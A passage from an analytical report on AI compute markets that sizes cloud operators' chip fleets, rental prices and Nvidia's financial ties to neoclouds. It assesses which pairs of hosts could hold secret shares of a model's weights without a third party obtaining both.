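The evidence on the other neoclouds conflicts. By April 2026 CoreWeave was citing an outside estimate that it was larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. Based on its fleet at the end of 2025, that would give companies such as Nebius, Lambda and Nscale about 50,000 H100-equivalents each on average. But Measured AI's *Neoclouds* puts the revenue of all neoclouds at about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026. CoreWeave's was under $2.7 billion in the second quarter, which would mean its competitors together took in more than three times as much. Part of the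 difference may be revenue from building or leasing data centres, and some competitors may have caught up during the year. CoreWeave has an interest in the first estimate, and Nebius, Lambda and Nscale are probably larger than it suggests.

Many other companies have smaller fleets. Voltage Park has 24,000 Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and related models), according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which lists known clusters as of July 2026. Burch and Margulies (2026) describe a wave of much smaller entrants, including the shoe company Allbirds.

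Air Street Press relies largely on public disclosures and misses most private fleets. It counts 460,904 Hopper chips in operation, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million in 2024 alone. A company missing from the list may still have thousands of chips.

### Developers, governments and laboratories

Most AI developers rent their chips, but SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, owns a large fleet. Its Colossus 1 and 2 data centres near Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. SpaceX now rents chips to outsiders, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic has already rented all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

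Anthropic is also buying its own chips. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, said it would deliver one gigawatt of them to Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. With a fleet of that size, Anthropic could be one of its own hosts. The number of chips already running is unknown.

Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, mostly or entirely Nvidia chips. There is no sign that it rents them out. The French developer Mistral has a cluster of 13,800 Blackwell chips, which went live by July 2026. Using the ratio at Abilene, about 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, this cluster is equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s.

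Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as their main source of computing power, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI does not break the Chinese figure down by company, so it can't be used to size individual fleets such as those of Alibaba and Tencent, which both run public clouds. The figure also excludes chips smuggled into mainland China in breach of US export controls in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

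Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that foreign governments support, and these projects made up about 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Most of the chips appear to belong to companies rather than states, so many of these owners are also neoclouds or telecoms firms. Deutsche Telekom runs 10,000 Blackwell chips in Munich, and SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea run 4,000 each. Larger projects are mostly still planned, including up to 600,000 chips for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 for South Korea's national programme. Air Street Press tracks Grace-Blackwell systems with roughly two million chips in total, and just under 5 percent of those chips were running in July 2026.

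Public supercomputers are much smaller than the large commercial fleets, but their sizes are published. JUPITER, at Germany's Jülich research centre, has 23,536 Hopper chips. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to get two machines with a total of 110,000 Blackwell chips. These centres have the hardware to hold a share, but they mainly give computing time to scientific projects, so running a company's commercial service would be unusual for them.

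The table lists the operators for which there is a capacity figure. For hyperscalers, the figure is the number of chips delivered, about 80 percent of which would have been running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter.

| Operator | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Date | Chip makers | Rents to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million delivered, about 4 million running | End of 2025 | Google, Nvidia | Yes |
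| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million delivered | End of 2025 | Nvidia, some AMD | Yes |
| Amazon | 2.5 million delivered | End of 2025 | Nvidia, Amazon | Yes |
| Meta | 2.25 million delivered | End of 2025 | Nvidia, some AMD | Planned |
| CoreWeave | About 1.5 million running | September 2026 | Nvidia | Yes |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million delivered | End of 2025 | Nvidia, some AMD | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 550,000 running | End of 2025 | Nvidia | Yes, since 2026 |
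| Tesla | 120,000 | September 2025 | Nvidia | No sign of it |
| Mistral | About 35,000 running | July 2026 | Nvidia | Unclear |
| Deutsche Telekom | About 25,000 running | July 2026 | Nvidia | Yes |
| Voltage Park | 24,000 running | July 2026 | Nvidia | Yes |
| JUPITER (Jülich) | 23,536 running | July 2026 | Nvidia | Mainly research projects |
| SoftBank | About 10,000 running | July 2026 | Nvidia | Unclear |
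| Naver | About 10,000 running | July 2026 | Nvidia | Yes |

### Chips to let

A large fleet is no use to a model owner if other customers have already booked it. In November 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that the company could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Rents for its older chips had risen 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter, a combined 37.5 percent. Customers are paying these prices, which supports chip rental companies' claims of scarcity. Epoch AI had already noted a rise of about 30 percent across the industry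 by May.

CoreWeave's customers have committed to spend $132.5 billion, which is nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of that money is for capacity CoreWeave has yet to build, so the figure does not mean that its present machines are booked for nine years. The commitments roughly doubled from $66.8 billion in nine months, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within the following three months. A new customer therefore competes with others who pay long in advance.

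Other neoclouds have promised large parts of their fleets too. *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026) lists a contract between Nebius and Meta worth up to $27 billion and one between IREN and Microsoft worth $9.7 billion. There is less evidence on how long such contracts run. Nscale's reported deal with Anthropic is for six years. Core Scientific has a twelve-year contract to provide data-centre space to CoreWeave, but buildings usually have longer leases than chips.

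Some operators have spare chips. SpaceX and Meta both bought chips for their own models and then looked for customers to rent them. SpaceX found customers within months and charged a high price. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. That would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if it covered only Colossus 1, but the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the actual rate is lower.

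CoreWeave takes in far less, about $9.2 million a year per megawatt by the calculation of Jim Chanos, an investor who bets against its shares. At the Abilene ratio, this is about $1.20 per H100-equivalent per hour, including idle time. The average has fallen over the past year despite the price rises, perhaps because most customers still pay the rates in their older contracts. A model owner who needs chips soon will probably pay more than $1.20, so the costs below are minimums.

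A slow service with 150 chips per host would cost about $4,300 a day for each host at that rate, and a customer could probably find that many chips even in a tight market. A commercial service would need 7,300 chips per host, using the lower estimate when the experts are visible, and each host would cost $210,000 a day. It would bring in about $26,000 a day at Mistral's prices, so the owner would have to charge about 16 times as much to cover two hosts, before paying for any dealer or data transfer, or making a profit.

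### Operators at each level

The next table compares the fleets above with the capacity levels, taking 80 percent of delivered chips as the hyperscalers' fleets. Its last column counts the operators that rent to outsiders and would need at most a tenth of their fleet for the job. That cutoff is arbitrary, but it helps separate operators that have enough chips from those that could plausibly spare them. An operator could commit a larger share, since SpaceX rented more than half of its fleet to one customer.

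| Capacity level | H100-equivalents per host | Operators with that many | Of these, rent to outsiders | Rent out, and need at most a tenth of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a share | 67 to 133 H200s | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Slow, low-volume service | About 150 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Commercial, experts visible (low estimate) | 7,300 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Commercial, experts visible (high estimate) | 86,000 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
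| Commercial, experts hidden (low estimate) | 147,000 | 7 | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Commercial, experts hidden (high estimate) | 1.7 million | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX are the six operators that rent out chips and have at least 86,000 of them. Only Google, Microsoft and Amazon have at least 1.7 million, and a job that size would take more than 40 percent of Google's running fleet and about 85 percent of Amazon's. No customer could realistically rent that many chips from two of them at once.

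The counts in the first two rows are far too low because they leave out Nebius, Lambda, Nscale, Crusoe, Fluidstack and IREN, which have no comparable capacity figures, and dozens of smaller clouds that would need to supply only about 20 servers with eight chips each. For storage or a slow service, a model owner can choose among dozens of operators.

The count at 86,000 is probably a little low too. A fleet of that size would earn about $900 million a year at CoreWeave's average rate. Measured AI attributes the vast majority of the neoclouds' $12 billion in quarterly revenue to CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack. If even half of that revenue comes from renting out chips, several of the five besides CoreWeave should earn more than $900 million a year from it. Adding all five would bring the number of operators that rent out chips at this level to eleven.

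Chinese operators could add more, but few at the higher levels. Their official purchases of about a million H100-equivalents would give at most a dozen companies 86,000 each, and the chips are unlikely to be spread that evenly.

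## Who owns and finances the operators

Up to eleven operators that rent out chips may have enough for a commercial service, but any two of them make a poor pair if a third party could obtain both weight shares. To check for this, the model owner has to trace who owns each operator, who lends to it and who supplies its chips. Nvidia has more than one of these roles at many neoclouds, selling them chips, buying their stock and guaranteeing some of their bills.

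### Checking an operator's ties

A company's own filings are the best place to start, since press reports often give only a deal's maximum value. Before each annual meeting, a US company with listed stock publishes the names of its directors and of every investor with more than 5 percent of its stock. The model owner should compare investors' votes as well as their stock. CoreWeave's founders, for example, hold a class of stock with ten votes per share, so an outside investor's share of the votes is smaller than its share of the company.

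Announcements often give a number of shares instead of a percentage. US companies list their total shares on the front of each quarterly report, so a reader can calculate the percentage. An option on 30 million new shares in a company that already has 300 million would come to 30 / 330, or about 9 percent of the company.

Publicly traded operators name lenders in the debt notes of their financial reports, and often attach their main loan contracts. In the US, lenders also record their claims on a borrower's equipment in state registers that anyone can search. Private operators publish far less, so the model owner would have to ask them for a list of investors and lenders. British companies such as Nscale must at least name anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares or votes.

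The supplier's accounts also show some of these ties. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) gives totals for its investments, its guarantees and its promises to rent capacity from "AI clouds", its term for neoclouds. It names almost none of the partners, so a model owner can see the size of the promises but would have to ask each operator which ones it received.

### Nvidia's stakes

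At the end of July 2026 Nvidia owned $99 billion of stock in other companies, up from about $40 billion six months earlier. Over that period it spent $42.4 billion on stock, sold $7.2 billion and gained $23.7 billion from rising valuations. An earlier balance sheet from Nvidia (2026) shows that about two-thirds of the increase came before the end of April.

Operators received only a small part of this money. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) cites an analysis of Nvidia's filings that put the company's direct investments in AI clouds at more than $7 billion, including some it had agreed to but not yet made.

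The largest stakes with published terms are in three listed neoclouds. Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave stock in January 2026, adding to an existing holding and bringing its total to roughly a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) valued the stake at about $4.4 billion that spring. In March Nvidia announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius, tied to a commitment to deploy five gigawatts of capacity. According to The Next Web, both stakes come with capacity reservations and agreements to develop systems jointly. These terms affect what the two companies build, but they don't give Nvidia any right to their customers' data.

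IREN gave Nvidia a five-year option to buy up to 30 million shares at $70 each, or $2.1 billion in all. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds* reports that the option depends on chip deployments and regulatory conditions. IREN stock cost about $15 in mid-November, according to the German article *KI-Cloud-Aktien*, so the option's price is almost five times that. Nvidia gets no votes from the option until it exercises it.

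Nvidia also joined funding rounds at Lambda ($480 million in February 2025), Nscale ($1.1 billion in September 2025) and Crusoe ($1.38 billion in October 2025). The companies published the size of each round but not how much Nvidia invested, so Nvidia's percentage stakes are unknown. Nvidia also already owned stock in Firmus, an Australian AI cloud that cancelled its stock-market listing in October 2026, and was discussing investing several hundred million dollars more.

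Nvidia's largest investments have gone to AI developers, who may be looking for hosts. It agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026. At the end of July it had committed another $25 billion to AI developers, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private firms. Nvidia's stakes in AI developers give it a reason to want their weights kept safe.

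### Unsold capacity, leases and guarantees

Nvidia is also a customer of the operators it supplies. In September 2025 it promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in a deal worth up to $6.3 billion that runs until 2032. Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that CoreWeave can borrow more because lenders face less risk when a wealthy buyer guarantees demand.

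In 2026 Nvidia began offering similar terms to several neoclouds. The operator buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to rent the capacity, typically for six years. The operator can take capacity back at any time and sell it to someone else at a higher price. If Nvidia has committed $100 million a year for a cluster and the operator finds other customers for 70 percent of it, Nvidia's obligation falls to about $30 million, and Nvidia may receive part of the revenue from those customers. These commitments totalled $36 billion at the end of July. By the end of October they had fallen to $32 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

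Nvidia also rents back chips that it has sold. At the end of July, it had committed $29 billion to cloud services for its own research, which includes its open models and self-driving car software. Press reports in September 2025 described a deal for Nvidia to rent about 18,000 of its own chips from Lambda for $1.5 billion. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that its commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the following quarter.

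Some operators cannot lease a data centre because the landlord doubts they will pay for long enough. Nvidia has guaranteed leases for some of them, so the landlord can collect from Nvidia if the operator defaults. These guarantees totalled $3.5 billion in July, and the operators had put $712 million in escrow to cover part of that amount.

Adding up such promises can make the neoclouds look more dependent than they are. Dina reports a total of $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, under a headline about neoclouds. Nvidia's own report can be used to break down that total.

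| Commitment, July 2026 | Amount | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for a campus in Ohio (signed in August) | $105 billion | OpenAI, which will rent the campus from SB Energy |
| Promises to rent capacity | $36 billion | Neoclouds |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20 billion | Not named |
| Lease guarantees | $3.5 billion | Neoclouds |

Only $39.5 billion of this, about a quarter, is clearly for neoclouds. The rest mostly supports OpenAI. The guarantees for neoclouds have probably grown since, because Nvidia's total guarantees reached $118 billion by the end of October, $13 billion more than the Ohio campus accounts for. Nvidia had not had to pay out on any of them by then.

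### Other guarantors and lenders

Google has made similar promises. In August 2025 it guaranteed $3.2 billion of the lease payments that Fluidstack, a neocloud, owed to TeraWulf, a data-centre company. In return it received warrants (rights to buy stock at a fixed price) for about 14 percent of TeraWulf. A month later it guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's payments to another landlord, Cipher Mining, in return for warrants for about 5 percent of that company. The warrants are for stock in the landlords, so a search of Fluidstack's investors alone would miss them. If a model owner chose Google and Fluidstack as its two hosts, Google would be liable for part of Fluidstack's rent if Fluidstack could not pay.

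Most neoclouds also borrow against their chips. An operator signs a customer to a multi-year contract, then borrows against the contract and the chips it will buy to fulfil it. The customer's payments repay the loan, and if they stop, the lender can take the chips. Activant Capital dates this kind of loan to early 2023 and notes that rating agencies class much of the debt as junk. The chips can lose value quickly. Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in 2023 and about $2 in 2025, though rents recovered during 2026.

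The same investment firms finance several operators. Blackstone and Magnetar led CoreWeave's $2.3 billion loan in 2023 and its $7.5 billion loan in 2024, and Magnetar also owned CoreWeave stock. Blue Owl has put money into data centres for CoreWeave, into the Abilene site that Crusoe built for Oracle, and into Meta's largest project, in Louisiana. Blue Owl owns part of the buildings, so it is more like a landlord than a lender.

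Nvidia may soon make it more common for operators to share lenders. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for its customers and partners. The investors would decide on each loan, and Nvidia could choose to guarantee part of the equipment's value at the end of the loan. It also held $3.3 billion in companies that finance infrastructure, and Dina reports that Nvidia had talked to insurers about loans backed by its chips. If these plans go ahead, two neoclouds with no direct connection could owe money to the same few funds.

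### The main deals by date

| Date | Deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nvidia joins a funding round at Lambda | $480 million for the whole round |
| August 2025 | Google guarantees Fluidstack's lease from TeraWulf | $3.2 billion |
| September 2025 | Nvidia promises to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity | Up to $6.3 billion |
| September 2025 | Nvidia joins a funding round at Nscale | $1.1 billion for the whole round |
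| September 2025 | Nvidia and OpenAI plan joint data centres | At least 10 gigawatts |
| October 2025 | Nvidia joins a funding round at Crusoe | $1.38 billion for the whole round |
| November 2025 | Nvidia agrees to invest in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion |
| January 2026 | Nvidia buys CoreWeave stock | $2 billion |
| February 2026 | Nvidia invests in OpenAI | $30 billion |
| March 2026 | Nvidia announces an investment in Nebius | $2 billion |
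| Spring 2026 | Nvidia obtains an option on IREN stock | Up to $2.1 billion |
| May to July 2026 | Nvidia promises to rent capacity from several neoclouds | $36 billion |
| August 2026 | Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion |
| October 2026 | Nvidia discusses a further investment in Firmus | Several hundred million dollars |

Nvidia is a party to thirteen of these fourteen deals. A December 2025 Guardian graphic, *Nvidia's deals*, already showed CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale in one network around the company. A model owner who found two neoclouds unconnected at the start of 2025 might have found them connected a year later.

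The pace may now slow. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that the company would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. She was running Nvidia at the time because Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. The board reinstated him eleven days after announcing his departure, so her caution may not last.

### Control, access and leverage

These ties do not all matter equally. The table tests each kind for control, access and leverage.

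| Tie | Control | Access to machines | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same majority owner or chief executive | Yes | Yes, through staff | Yes |
| Minority stake | Rarely | No | Some, if the operator needs more money from the investor |
| Option or warrant | None before exercise | No | Little |
| Promise to rent unsold capacity | No | Only to the machines it rents | Some, when the promise comes up for renewal |
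| Renting chips back | No | As a tenant, if separation is weak | Some, as a customer |
| Lease guarantee | No | Not normally | Some, if the operator needs another |
| Loan secured on chips | Only after a default | Could seize the chips | Strong when the operator is close to default |
| Part-ownership of the building | No | Possibly, through building staff | Some, over renewals |
| Chip supply | No | Not normally | Strong if the operator has no other supplier |
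| Index fund's stake | No | No | Very little |

Two operators under common control should never hold shares of the same model. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, so this rules out pairing their fleets. The restriction barely narrows the model owner's options, because Tesla shows no sign of renting out chips.

Nvidia could gain access to the shares by renting machines from both hosts. Only the operators' security would then separate its staff and software from the shares in the same buildings. That security may be poor. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said he had spoken to "top" neoclouds that did not understand the basics of isolating customers from one another or physically protecting a data centre. He said only one had strong enough safeguards for him to consider it for his customers' work. One executive's conversations are weak evidence about a whole industry,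 but the model owner can ask operators the same questions before signing and request machines that no other customer uses.

A lender gets access to the hardware only if the operator defaults, and even then it may get little. Chips lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off, so the main danger is a copy of the share on a disk. Encrypting the disks would remove most of that risk. A more realistic concern is that one lender could pressure two struggling hosts at once by threatening to call in their loans.

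Index funds are less of a concern than a list of owners suggests. Vanguard, BlackRock and similar managers hold several percent of most listed operators, because many of their funds copy a market index. They have some influence because they vote on directors, but they have no access to data centres. An index fund also cannot credibly threaten to sell its stock, since it must hold whatever is in the index. If a model owner counted a shared index-fund owner as a tie between two operators, almost no pairs of listed operators would qualify as independent.

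### How much a minority stake matters

An investor with a tenth of an operator's stock cannot outvote the other owners. The directors have to act for the company as a whole, and obeying an order to hand over a customer's secret share would expose it to lawsuits and the loss of other customers. Nvidia's stakes are usually small and in companies with plenty of other customers, as The Next Web points out in reply to critics who say that Nvidia funds the demand for its own chips. The operators are also protected by their contracts with Nvidia, under which Nvidia cannot cancel a six-year promise to rent capacity because an operator refused an improper request, and the operator can take the capacity back whenever it likes.

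Nvidia would also have a lot to lose. Fortune (2026) reports that Kress expected AI laboratories, whose weights would be at risk, to bring in about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. Activant Capital argues that Nvidia supports neoclouds partly to avoid depending on a few hyperscalers, which can bargain for lower prices and are designing their own chips. A scandal that drove customers from neoclouds back to the hyperscalers would increase that dependence.

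All of this makes it unlikely that Nvidia would try to collect shares of the weights, but it might still be able to. An operator's current contracts may be safe, but it will soon need more chips and more credit, and Nvidia decides who gets both. Nvidia reported in August that supply was short, so it has to choose among buyers. It did so in 2023, when CoreWeave was filling large H100 orders while many Microsoft and Amazon cloud customers were still waiting.

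Financing gives Nvidia influence over some operators even where it has few or no votes. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for companies that buy its chips. When Huang resigned, planned deals at Nscale and Firmus depended on whether Nvidia would keep investing, according to The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint*. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had lost more than half their market value in the three months to mid-November, as investors worried that Nvidia would cut its support. Each rose at least 20 percent on the day Huang returned. Nvidia's own stock rose 32 percent that day, so part of the gain probably reflected relief about the whole sector. These moves still suggest that investors think the three companies would struggle without Nvidia.

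Nvidia has also used its credit to obtain promises from others. In exchange for Nvidia's guarantees, a site in Ohio will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia made this ordinary commercial demand openly, and nobody has reported it asking an operator for a customer's data. It has real leverage, but using that leverage to collect two shares would be hard, because two companies would have to break their contracts in secret and a refusal or leak at either one would expose Nvidia.

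Nvidia's leverage over an operator depends on what else the operator could buy. Google and Amazon can use their own chips, although Epoch AI cites an analyst who claims Google has had to buy many Nvidia chips because it cannot get enough TPUs. Microsoft and Meta have less choice, but they can borrow without Nvidia's help. Hyperscalers also brought in 55 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, so cutting one off would hurt Nvidia too. Most neoclouds have neither protection. TensorWave uses only AMD chips, so it has no Nvidia supply to lose, but its fleet is probably much smaller than those of the largest neoclouds.

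Hosts that use the same chips can have the same flaws, so a single weakness in the hardware or its software could expose both shares.

The model owner can avoid Nvidia's leverage by choosing the right hosts. If two hosts each hold one additive share, only one of them needs to be able to refuse Nvidia, as Google or Amazon could. With replicated shares or an outside dealer, two of the three parties must be free of Nvidia's leverage.

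## Which operators rent capacity to one another and to AI developers

Even if two hosts have separate owners and lenders, the model owner still has to ask where each will run its share. Cloud companies rent chips from one another, so the company that signs the contract may not operate the machines. Many cloud companies also rent chips to AI developers, and some of these companies may already have an unencrypted copy of the weights the owner wants to hide.

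### Whose machines run the share

Microsoft owns millions of AI chips, but demand for its cloud has grown faster than it can build, so it also rents capacity from neoclouds. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of this capacity out to its own customers. Microsoft has committed more than $80 billion to renting computing power from other clouds, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026).

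Suppose the owner splits a weight of 7 into 9 and 8, as before, and gives the 9 to Microsoft and the 8 to Nebius. If Microsoft runs its part on machines it rents from Nebius, Nebius physically holds both shares and can add them up. Microsoft has not colluded with anyone and may not know who the other host is.

It is unclear how often Microsoft would place outside customers on machines it rents from other operators. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* reports that Microsoft wanted its largest Nebius contract for its own teams, which leaves more room for customers in Microsoft's own buildings. That contract covers about 100,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the fleet that Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. An outside customer would therefore probably end up on Microsoft's own machines, but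 a model owner shouldn't rely on that.

Other large operators also rent from one another. SpaceX rents capacity to Google, and Meta has signed deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft rented chips from Oracle for its Bing search engine under a 2023 agreement but has declined to renew it. The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* says Oracle's older Nvidia chips no longer met Microsoft's needs.

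The building often belongs to yet another company. Measured AI describes landlords, mostly former bitcoin miners such as TeraWulf, Cipher and Core Scientific, that own land with a power connection. Neoclouds lease space from them for 10 to 15 years and fill it with chips. In October 2025 Nscale announced that it would supply Microsoft with about 240 megawatts at a Texas site owned by the cryptocurrency miner Ionic Digital, according to The Insider's *FT*. If Microsoft put a customer's share there, Microsoft would have signed the customer's contract, Nscale would run the machines and Ionic Digital would own the site.

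Two neoclouds can also rent halls from the same landlord. If each held a share of the weights in those halls, one of the landlord's employees could try to steal both, but would still have to get into a locked cage and attack a running server for each. CoreWeave warns investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that it does not control the operation of the data centres it leases and cannot be sure their security measures are sufficient.

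Public records do not always show which operators rent capacity to one another or to AI developers. The data-centre company Hut 8 signed a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease in Texas without naming the tenant, according to Fierce Network's *Neoclouds Hut 8, IREN bag big name and big money contracts*. The owner of the weights therefore has to ask each host directly.

| Question for each host | Answer that should worry the owner |
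|---|---|
| At which addresses will the share and its backups be? | On the same campus as the other share |
| Who owns the machines, and who repairs and administers them? | The other host, or a contractor that also works for it |
| Who owns the building, and who can enter the hall? | A landlord whose staff can also enter the other host's hall |
| May the host move the share to other sites or to rented machines? | Yes, without asking the owner |
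| Which customers bring in more than a tenth of its revenue? | The other host |
| Has the host, or a company it rents from, run this model unencrypted? | Yes |

The owner can check part of the first answer by timing messages between the two hosts. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply arrives within 0.02 milliseconds, the machines are at most 2 kilometres apart. A slow reply doesn't show that they are farther apart, since a busy network or a deliberate delay could also cause it.

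The hosts can generate tokens faster when they are close together, which makes the owner more likely to put them on a shared campus. With 50 kilometres of fibre between the hosts, the round trips for one token would take just over a second in total, compared with the two and a half minutes estimated earlier for long-distance hosts. Two sites in the same region would therefore avoid most of the delay without sharing a landlord.

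### Customers that dominate an operator

Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The *2025 Annual Report* puts Microsoft's 2025 share at about 67 percent, or $3.4 billion of $5.1 billion. No other customer reached 10 percent that year.

The table lists some of the large contracts between neoclouds and their main customers. Most of the amounts are maximums or totals reported by the press.

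| Customer | Operator | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nscale | About $23 billion in several agreements, including $14 billion in Texas and $6.2 billion in Norway | By November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Nebius | $19.4 billion | 2025 |
| Microsoft | IREN | $9.7 billion | November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Lambda | "Multi-billion", exact amount not public | November 2025 |
| Meta | Nebius | Up to $27 billion | Reported in 2026 |
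| Meta | CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion, until December 2031 | September 2025 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $6.5 billion for one order, until May 2031 | September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Nscale | $45 billion | Reported in 2026 |

The Nscale total, from a Bloomberg tally that BeBeez reposted, is out of date. Microsoft has since pulled out of a British project worth about $3 billion and let an option to expand in Texas lapse. But Microsoft's business with Lambda is growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*, reports that Lambda borrowed about $1 billion for chips that Microsoft will lease.

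An operator's order book shows which customers it will depend on later. BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, an investor website's summary, says that no customer made up more than about 35 percent of CoreWeave's orders by late 2025, down from about 85 percent at the start of that year. If this is right, Microsoft's share of revenue should fall as CoreWeave delivers the newer contracts. Anthropic's contract makes up about 44 percent of Nscale's $103 billion order book.

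A dominant customer doesn't automatically get access to the operator's other machines. Microsoft has sent staff to Nebius's site in New Jersey and to Nscale's and IREN's sites in Texas to check that the data centres meet its specifications, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Inspecting a building site doesn't let Microsoft read another customer's data. Microsoft would gain access if its staff could enter a hall where the other customer's servers were running, or if it administered a network that both used. The owner can prevent this by requiring a separate hall and separate administrator accounts.

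Customers' leverage over operators is harder to rule out. CoreWeave uses only Nvidia chips because its customers' contracts require them. IREN changed the design of a network at Microsoft's request, which delayed part of the project from late 2026 to early 2027, although IREN will pay no penalty. When Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of neoclouds, shares in IREN fell about 17 percent in a day, Nebius about 14 percent and CoreWeave about 10 percent, according to Reuters' *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*. Worries about new limits on data centres after the US elections probably explain part of the falls.

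These are ordinary commercial demands, though, and there is evidence that Microsoft cannot dictate to its suppliers. In 2025, when Microsoft provided two-thirds of its revenue, CoreWeave annoyed many Microsoft managers by hiring away several important employees and signing a contract directly with OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner. Long contracts protect the operator until they come up for renewal, and the chip shortage makes it easier to replace a customer. Figure AI took some of the Texas capacity that Microsoft did not want, and Oracle says it is renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20 percent above the original prices.

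Microsoft may also lose interest in the neoclouds, which would reduce its leverage over them because a threat to leave would matter less. Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, told investors in March 2026 that he considered the company's business with Microsoft and Meta temporary.

Relying on one large customer for revenue should not disqualify an operator, but it does matter if that customer is the other host. If Microsoft and CoreWeave were the two hosts, Microsoft would already have one secret share and would need to pressure only CoreWeave to get the second. A cautious owner would therefore not pair them, at least until Microsoft accounts for well under half of CoreWeave's revenue. If neither host were Microsoft, it would have to obtain secret shares from two companies, which would be much harder to keep secret.

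### Which clouds run which developers' models

Many of the largest potential hosts compete with the model owner. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have teams that develop large AI models, and Epoch AI considers Google's and Meta's much more advanced than Microsoft's and Amazon's. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic. But a single share is useless to any host, including a competitor.

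A bigger problem for OpenAI and Anthropic is that their suppliers already run their models. According to Epoch AI's documentation on who uses AI chips, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity the two developers use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million |
| Main suppliers in 2025 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Amazon, Google |
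| Other suppliers | Google (signed in 2025), Amazon (signed in 2026) | SpaceX, CoreWeave (both added in 2026) |
| Clouds that sell its models through their own services | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |

Anthropic had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips at two sites in Indiana and Mississippi, roughly half of all the compute it used. It has also contracted with Nscale, but construction of the West Virginia site is behind schedule.

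The last row of the table refers to services such as Amazon's, which sells businesses access to Anthropic's Claude and runs the model in its own cloud. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over the machines. Such services probably used about 10 percent of Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025. Microsoft's machines for running OpenAI's models may have added up to about 25 percent to the capacity that OpenAI rented directly.

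### Hosts that already have the weights

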